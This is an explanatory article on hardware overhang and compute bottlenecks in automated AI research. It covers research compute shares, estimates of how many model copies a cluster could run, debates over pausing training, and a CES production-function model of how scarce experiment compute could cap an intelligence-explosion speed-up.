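# Hardware overhang, compute bottlenecks and the gap between AI research progress and deployed capability

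## How AI progress is made and what the forecasts are about

Hardware overhang and compute bottleneck are two ideas about how the supply of computer chips will affect AI research once AI systems do much of that research themselves. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips large enough to run many powerful AI systems as soon as the software for one exists. A compute bottleneck is a limit on research speed that more or better researchers cannot lift without more computing power. One data centre can have both if it has enough chips to run a very large workforce of AI researchers but too few for the experiments their research would require. Whether AI could soon improve many times faster than it does now depends a good deal on which of the two matters more.

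### Three uses of computing power

AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute produces a finished model. During a training run, thousands of chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well or solves practice problems. Inference compute runs an existing model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before any of them go into a finished model.

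Experiments get the least public attention and probably take most of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models the company released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest of the spending covers experiments and other work, such as generating artificial training data. The figures also count dollars rather than calculations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Correcting for both would narrow the gap between experiments and final runs, but probably not close it.

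AI developers use much of the compute left over from research to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. It puts 2025 spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Arguments about compute bottlenecks often hold the stock of chips fixed for simplicity, but they are about what happens if research labour grows much faster than even this expanding supply of compute.

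### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Research labour is the work of thinking up, building and judging improvements, whether people or AI systems do it. Much of its output is greater algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

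Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, combines the two sources of progress. Suppose a laboratory can use 100 units of computation on a training run this year. Next year it has twice as many chips, and its researchers have found methods that reach the same result with a third of the computation. Its physical compute is then 200 units and its efficiency has tripled, so its effective compute is 600 of the original units. If it had bought no new chips, its effective compute would still have risen to 300.

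The rate at which efficiency improves is important but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for the whole training process that include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. For the long first stage of training alone, one estimate is threefold a year, while another varies with scale, from about 1.5-fold a year for small models to 2.5-fold for the largest. If progress does depend on scale, a single multiplier is only an approximation, and small experiments may be a poor guide to how much a method helps a large model.

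### One research cycle

A researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. At this stage, the idea takes labour but almost no computing power. Somebody has to read, argue and decide whether to test it. That decision requires research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying.

The researcher then writes code and tries the new order on a model much smaller than the eventual product. Labour is still the main cost. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, studied the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. Of these runs, 42% each used less than one GPU-day (one chip working for one day), and together they used a negligible share of the compute. Bugs, bad settings or designs that did not work caused 1,472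 runs to produce models too poor to use.

An idea that works in small tests goes to a larger one, since a change that helps a small model may do little for a big one. At this stage, chips become the main expense. In the Moshi project, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs, each using more than three GPU-years, accounted for 30% of the total. People still monitor these runs and interpret the results, but they spend much of the time waiting. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected this to continue because finding better algorithms often takes expensive experiments, however much thinking is available.

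Next, the improvement has to be included in a training run for a real product, which takes a lot of labour and compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how staff write evaluations, build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into the main run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others. The run then uses training compute, often for months. Once the model is finished, staff test it and decide whether to release it, and from then on it uses inference compute.

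In two projects whose total compute has been added up, most of the chip time went on the middle of this cycle. Training the released version of Moshi took less than 4% of the project's compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development used 82.2% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open language models (6.85 million of 8.34 million). The share was lowest for the long first stage of training, at 68.5%, and above 90% for every later stage, because each stage has its own settings and data choices to test. Both projects were far smaller than a leading company's, and Kyutai was a new laboratory building everything from scratch, which probably raised Moshi's development share. Still, the results fit the company accounts that Denain and Wu examined.

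Judging by the Moshi logs, novel work of the kind forecasters hope AI researchers will do seems to need more compute for experiments. Total compute for the project's fairly standard language model was about 6.5 times that of the final run. For the speech model, which nobody had built in that form before, the ratio was about 40.

AI systems that take over research labour run on inference compute, so they compete for chips with customers, training runs and their own experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that writing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on the share of research spending that already goes to running AI researchers.

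### Feedback loops and the intelligence explosion

The cycle becomes a loop when the finished model helps with the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In current use the term means very fast AI progress that comes from AI improving AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops that could drive one:

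- **Software.** AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using models. The main delay is training the next model, which takes about three months, and smaller refinements take less.
- **Chip design.** AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each new chip computes more. Factories then have to adopt the design and make a stock of the new chips, which takes many months.
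- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

Only the software loop can run without new hardware, because a better training method raises the effective compute of existing chips. A better chip design has no effect until someone manufactures the chips. For this reason, a software intelligence explosion, one with no added hardware, could be the most sudden kind, and the dispute over experiment compute matters most for it.

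A feedback loop in which AI improves AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought, an explosion requires that doubling the input to research more than doubles the output. Otherwise, progress speeds up at first when AI takes over the work, but may then slow again. Good thought an explosion was certain once machines could design machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow, since ideas can become harder to find and one scarce input can hold back the whole loop.

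### How fast, and with or without people

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Acceleration is how many times faster capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. It is usually much smaller than uplift because the rate of progress also depends on chips.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how much a fourfold uplift in researcher productivity would speed up AI progress if experiment compute did not change. The essay's rough guess is that the speed of algorithmic research rises with labour to the power 0.55, which gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Algorithms account for perhaps two-thirds of AI progress, and the remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. The overall acceleration is therefore about ⅔ × 2.15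 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75. The essay considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range the overall acceleration varies from about 1.3 to about 2.1. In a note by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, the author expects R&D to go twice as fast at about 3.5-fold researcher uplift, which is close to the essay's central guess for research alone.

How fast automated research progresses and whether people stay in the loop are separate questions, though discussions often merge them. Suppose a laboratory's research cycle takes ten weeks, with two weeks of labour followed by eight weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI does all the labour instantly, with no people involved, the cycle shortens to eight weeks and research goes 25% faster. Now suppose the cycle has nine weeks of labour and one week of experiments. If AI does eight weeks of the labour instantly and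 people keep the last week for choosing directions and judging results, the cycle falls to two weeks, so research goes five times as fast with people involved in every cycle.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **People direct the research** | AI is a modest aid, or human review and decisions hold up each cycle | People choose directions and judge results; AI does most of the coding, testing and analysis |
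| **AI does the research without people** | AI runs every step but waits for experiments, or good ideas become harder to find | AI designs its successors, and each generation speeds up the next |

Fast progress with people still involved is close to the future Anthropic thinks most likely on present evidence, in which AI development is largely automated but humans still set the direction. The forum essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* goes further and argues that, for now, combining people with AI is a better way to speed up research than waiting for AI that can do whole projects alone.

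Under ordinary definitions, AI research could be automated and still progress slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A company that replaced its researchers with systems that only just met that standard, on the same budget, would gain very little speed. Anthropic's description of full autonomy also allows for slow progress, because the pace would depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods.

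The two questions also need different measurements. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. These ratings measure autonomy, so a task's rating can rise from 2 to 5 with little effect on the pace of research if something else was the bottleneck.

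## Hardware overhang: what spare computing power would do

Once AI systems can do most AI research work, the size of the research workforce depends on how many of them the available chips can run. With a hardware overhang, that number would be very large from the first day. This argument predates today's language models, and its first version relied on an assumption about hardware that no longer holds.

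### Why a late breakthrough might be more sudden

By 2010, several prominent AI researchers had forecast that computers with the processing power of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades. They thought the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics doubted that the software would follow so soon, since having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program a mind. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came long after the hardware.

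Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarizes the argument the two had presented the day before, compares two cases. ("Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion and the upheaval it would bring.) If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI runs on about the largest machine its builders can afford. That leaves no computing power for more copies, so the explosion can go no faster than the hardware supply grows. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it could have run a human-level AI. When somebody finds the missing idea, existing machines can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. An early singularity would therefore be slower and more predictable than a late one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

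The evidence that software was the limit came from the history of computing. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks: experiments take time, later work has to wait for their results, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot outdo 1,000 working for ten. But such bottlenecks would also make a sudden explosion less likely. If ten times as many human researchers do not find the key ideas much sooner, a million AI copies might not either, unless they also think faster or better than people.

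The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how fast a human-level AI might become far more capable than people. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called "recalcitrance". Spare hardware makes recalcitrance low because adding chips takes no new ideas. In a discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a participant replied that developers had probably used up this advantage already and that it could only help once. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly objects that developers of a promising AI would already be running it on nearly all the hardware they could get, since using less would mean giving up profit.

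AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, defines an overhang by the chips that already exist when the software for powerful AI arrives. The chips don't have to be idle beforehand, but their owners must be able to divert them to AI. In the opposite case, the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare.

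Put together, the argument that an overhang would cause a sudden jump in AI progress has four premises:

1. When developers finish the first AI that can do research as well as people, enough chips exist to run a great many copies of it.
2. The developers can divert those chips to it quickly.
3. The copies can do far more research work than the human researchers they join.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, stops the extra work from speeding up progress.

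For Shulman and Sandberg, the first premise held only if the software came late. Modern AI models take far more hardware to train than to run, so even an early breakthrough could now come with an overhang. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. A company can therefore use every chip it has for training and still finish with enough hardware to run a large number of copies.

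### Three meanings of the term

*Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reports that researchers use the term in several ways. When Stein-Perlman asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered this useless as a concept, since with good enough methods very little hardware would do. The post advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. Three of the meanings matter most for forecasts:

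| Meaning | What is in surplus | What sets off the jump | What the jump consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running copies** | Chips that can run a finished model many times over | Developers finish the first sufficiently capable model | Many more workers of the same ability |
| **Undiscovered algorithm** | Money and chips for much larger training runs | Somebody finds a much better algorithm | A more capable model, once developers scale up the algorithm |
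| **Pause** | Chips and methods that pile up while a rule limits training | The rule ends | A more capable model from a much larger training run |

A commenter on the post called the second of these a "pre-AGI" overhang. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commenter said such an overhang might already exist if current algorithms could reach AGI with a scaling effort smaller than the Manhattan Project, or if they needed a few insights that researchers have a realistic chance of finding first.

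Evidence for one kind of overhang may be weak evidence for the others. The overhang in running copies depends on inference compute, while the other two kinds depend on training compute. A company might be able to run ten million copies of its best model and still be unable to train a better one any sooner.

### How many copies could one cluster run?

This example uses round numbers that do not describe any particular model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 operations over 100 days. To produce a token, the model performs two operations with each of 10^12 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

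- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second.
- Each token takes 2 × 10^12 operations, so the same hardware could generate about 58 million tokens a second.
- At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 1.16 million copies.

The model's size has little effect on the number of copies the cluster could run. By a standard approximation, the long first stage of training takes six operations per parameter for every token the model reads, three times as many as generating a token takes. In another 100 days, the cluster could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model read in training. A model ten times larger that read the same text would need ten times the hardware both to train and to run, so the number of copies would stay the same. In practice, companies train larger models on more text, which increases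 the number of copies.

Chips are less efficient at running models than at training them, but the calculation assumes they are equally efficient. In training, a model processes long stretches of text in parallel. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and each copy's working memory of its task so far, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed when running models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes 40% for training. Together, these figures would cut the 1.16 million copies to between 145,000 and 870,000.

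Long tasks reduce the number further, because each copy has to keep more text in working memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. An AI researcher that had to keep a large body of code and past results in working memory would run nearer the slower rate. The constraint is easing, though: a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

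Published estimates of how many AI copies could run use different methods, but are in the hundreds of thousands or millions. The forum essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) starts with the 24,000 chips Meta used to train a version of its Llama 3 model. Each chip could generate 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. One commenter objected that memory would run out long before processing power. If human-level AI needed a model of 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's private memory were 1% of that size, a million copies would need about 10 million chips.

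Epoch AI's 2025 estimate counted workers instead of copies. It divided OpenAI's estimated output of about 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens equivalent to a person's workday. If people think at about 380 words a minute, a workday is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that AI could already do.

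The wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many tokens a piece of work takes. If the first model that can do original research has to think ten times as long about each problem, the same chips provide a tenth of the workforce. Even so, the first premise seems fairly safe. By Epoch AI's count, about 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies, and not all of them are researchers. The lowest figure from the illustrative example is more than ten times that.

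### Are the chips spare, and could a company divert them?

Very few of the world's AI chips are idle. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) argues that there was an overhang before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly in chip factories. These factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, largely for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but demand has overtaken supply, and rental prices for four-year-old chips have started to rise after falling. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) found that leading laboratories were worried they had bought too little compute. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though its measures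 of demand are rough.

An overhang in the AI Impacts sense requires chips that their owners can divert, even if those chips are already in use. A laboratory can most easily divert its own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic to 1.2 million. OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers. It could technically switch that half to running AI systems that do research, and do so quickly, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers, it would have to divert all the compute that serves customers.

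A laboratory could also look for chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and scientific uses, among other things. Some of it can be rented. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals take time to negotiate and push up prices for everyone else. Rental prices for chips had already risen about 30% that year.

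A sudden jump would therefore have to start with the chips a laboratory already controls. That limits the overhang but does not remove it, because even a tenth of those chips could run enough AI systems to form a large research workforce.

### Would a million copies do the work of a million researchers?

*Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress, and argues that progress should speed up substantially if human-level AI workers matched or outnumbered them. This assumes AI that can do the whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Until a model does, running a million copies would provide a great deal of some kinds of work but none of others.

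Even fully capable copies would differ from a million people. In the discussion under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, several commenters pointed out that identical copies share blind spots, whereas human researchers make different mistakes and notice different things. One questioned whether intelligence "stacks", since many weaker models working together had so far not matched one stronger model. The essay's author thought it mattered more that a single update can pass what one copy learns to all the others, while people have to teach each other slowly. If such updates worked well, a laboratory could teach one copy's discovery to the whole workforce within hours.

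Running copies faster might help more than running more of them. Research is partly serial, as Sandberg argued, so extra researchers cannot start on steps that depend on unfinished ones. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person can finish a chain of such steps 50 times faster, at least where the steps need only thought. Dean forecast in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, mostly on chips built for running models. This forecast depends on large gains in efficiency before then, so AI that was ready sooner would run slower or in fewer copies.

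Companies would also have other uses for the copies. One commenter argued that AI workers would not do AI research if other work paid better, and asked why far more people were not already doing AI research if nothing paid better. Investors now spend enormous sums on AI research, which weakens the objection, but a company short of chips would still have to choose between using them for research and using them to serve paying customers.

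These points suggest that a million copies would do less than a million varied human experts on the same projects, but still much more than today's research staff.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

A different version of the argument has appeared in debates about whether to slow AI down. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in it that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", where takeoff is the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. The statement also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute.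 By the same reasoning, such a limit could create an overhang if developers kept buying chips while it was in force.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) sets out the argument in more detail, though its two authors were outside OpenAI and did not fully accept it. Safety research and regulation can keep up with AI more easily if it improves steadily, which is more likely if developers use new chips as they arrive. A moratorium on large training runs would let unused capacity build up, so capabilities would jump when the moratorium ended. Time is also more useful late in the process, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly. On this view, a delay now would add time early on but leave less of it for that later work.

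The size of the leap would depend on how much of the missed growth developers could make up. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a rule froze it for two years and developers then caught up completely, the next run would be 16 to 25 times larger than the last. If growth resumed at its old rate, there would be no leap, and each later increase would come two years late. Stein-Perlman, in the AI Impacts essay, expected something in between. A company learns how to manage a run of 10^28 operations partly by doing one of 10^27 first. A pause would also reduce the revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

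The rule would also have to end suddenly. Stein-Perlman listed several ways this could happen: the rule might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. A limit that rose a little each year would release the extra compute gradually, and a rule that lasted and nobody could evade would not release it at all.

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for cases in other technologies similar to a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that is then completely lifted, and found none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the lack of examples in other technologies is weak evidence about AI.

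Some of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do more harm than good from the claim that it would help less than it first appears. For example, one commenter on an essay making the case for short timelines guesses that a pause would gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three at a more advanced level. On those numbers, the pause does net harm only if a month at the more advanced level is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter on the essay thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would mean the pause does net harm, though there is little evidence for either estimate.

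The argument also assumes that chips keep accumulating. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that advanced AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a means of control. If they slowed chip production as well as model training, fewer chips would accumulate. In 2010, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing hardware progress but doubted that anyone would want to. The argument is strongest against a temporary cap on training runs that leaves chip production alone and ends all at once. It is much weaker against restrictions on chips or a cap that rises gradually.

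### Enough chips for researchers, too few for their experiments

Forecasters disagree most about the fourth premise, that nothing else holds research back. In Dean's forecast, running the million fast AI researchers takes about 6% of the company's compute, and their experiments take 35%.

The illustrative cluster would perform the final training run's 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 10^25 a day. An experiment 1% of that size would occupy every chip for a day, leaving none to run the AI researchers. If a thousand human researchers took turns, each could run such an experiment about once every three years, while each of a million AI copies could run one about every 2,700 years. The copies could run far more small tests, pool their ideas and choose only the best for large experiments. How quickly they could improve AI would then depend on how much they could learn from small tests and careful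 thought.

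## The view that scarce computing power will cap the speed-up

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a workforce of automated researchers would get very far with small tests and careful thought. They accept that AI systems may one day do all of AI research, but think this alone would probably not cause a software intelligence explosion, because research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips that have to be manufactured.

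### Why experiments might set the pace

Earlier work at Epoch AI estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find in several fields of software. It concluded that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett concede this, but think effort is probably not the only input. They find it more plausible that progress also takes experimental data, and that each input is less useful without the other. Extra AI researchers would then speed up progress until experiments ran short. After that, further speed-up would require the physical work of getting more chips. AI could speed up that work too, but only once chip factories and their suppliers used it widely.

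Tom Davidson clearly summarizes the argument, though he disagrees with it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to test their ideas. AI researchers could waste less compute by designing better experiments, but an experiment can only be designed so well, and past that point adding researchers would not bring results any sooner. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last while the number of chips stays the same.

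The direct evidence for this view is thin, as its proponents admit. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show how much progress would suffer without more of them. The two could also have grown together for other reasons, such as hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over much the same period.

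Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated large parts of research without an explosion, but this evidence is now dated. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that METR found Anthropic's overall rate of capabilities progress had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. O'Shei, a software developer, still expects a cap, because engineers who write code faster still have to wait for time on a cluster. The doubling is compatible with either view, since a capped speed-up and an explosion would look much the same at the start.

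### How the ceiling follows from the formula

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- **Y** is the speed of AI software progress, with today's speed set to 1.
- **K** is the compute available for research. Today's amount is 1.
- **L** is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Today's amount is also 1.
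- **α** (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. Starting from today's amounts, 1% more compute raises the speed by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%.
- **ρ** (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is another way of expressing ρ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly a company shifts between inputs when their relative prices change. At σ = 0.7, if labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about 7% more labour per unit of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and economists call the inputs complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

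To find the ceiling, hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit:

1. Since K = 1, the compute term αK^ρ is simply α.
2. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L grows, and eventually approaches zero.
3. The bracket therefore shrinks towards α.
4. The speed Y approaches α^(1/ρ) and can never pass it.

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, for instance, 1/ρ is −2.5, and 0.5^(−2.5) is about 5.7. AI software could then improve at most about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company ran. The next table gives this limit for other values of ρ, with α still at 0.5.

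| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α). More labour then always helps, though by less and less. The rows barely differ at ten times today's labour but differ enormously at higher multiples, so a modest speed-up from today's AI tools is little evidence of where the ceiling is.

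The ceiling is sensitive to α, though Davidson treats it as the less important number. At ρ = −0.4, an α of 0.3 gives a ceiling of 20 and an α of 0.7 gives 2.4. Davidson defends 0.5 because companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. Spending data suggest a somewhat higher α. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula, and they cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceiling would be 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, much lower than in the table.

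Erdil and Barnett go beyond claiming a cap on speed and write that an elasticity of 0.7 would make an explosion fizzle out before software had become ten times more efficient. Davidson could not tell how they reached that figure. They may have reasoned that the feedback loop weakens long before the speed reaches its ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, another 1% of labour raises the speed by 0.5% at the start, by 0.28% once labour has grown tenfold, and by 0.06% once it has grown a thousandfold. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the benefit of each further 1% gain almost in half, and a loop that was only just strong enough to sustain itself at the start would already have failed.

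### What factories reveal about AI research

The figure of 0.7 comes from American factories. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated how easily individual plants swap workers for machinery, then combined those estimates with the effect of production shifting between plants. It found an elasticity of about 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, stable since 1970. The version published in 2021 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline. With α at 0.5, that range puts the ceiling on the speed-up of AI research between 2 and 5 times.

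Other estimates for the same two inputs vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average elasticity was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems, including journals' preference for publishing certain results. In Davidson's formula, an elasticity of 0.9 caps the speed-up at 512 times, and 0.3 caps it at 1.35 times. The corrected figure favours the sceptics, but it implies that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would speed up AI software progress by only about a third. Few people on either side would accept that, which suggests that factories are a poor guide to AI research.

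One of Davidson's further objections to the analogy is that economists usually measure substitution where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This weakens the evidence for any particular ceiling but doesn't imply a higher one, since the true curve could flatten sooner than the formula implies as easily as later.

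The timescale matters too. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers and no new machines, the workers get in each other's way, but over the years its managers find ways to use them. Davidson borrows this explanation from the economist Chad Jones, who used it to reconcile low short-run elasticities with long-run growth, for which ρ = 0 fits well. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their laboratory within days or weeks, and if they did, the ceiling would disappear. But they might need many experiments to find and check a way of doing AI research with far fewer.

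Estimates from AI companies would be better than any of these, but so far they conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour and compute are substitutes in one model and complements in another.

### Better researchers and cheaper experiments

The factory studies compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast as now. That change alone would push the speed-up slightly past the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, either ρ is closer to zero than in manufacturing or good researchers learn more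 from each experiment.

Learning more from each experiment would raise the ceiling but not remove it, unless researchers could keep improving their experiments indefinitely. In the formula, learning more per experiment has the same effect as adding compute. If choosing and designing experiments better tripled what researchers learned from each chip, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 17.

Davidson gives a reason why scarce computing power may never stop progress. Whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability, so each success would raise the limit on further progress. This argument assumes that tests at a fixed level of ability stay useful. Sceptics answer that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, which are a sizeable fraction of the size of the largest training runs, and that the compute they need does not fall as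 frontier models grow.

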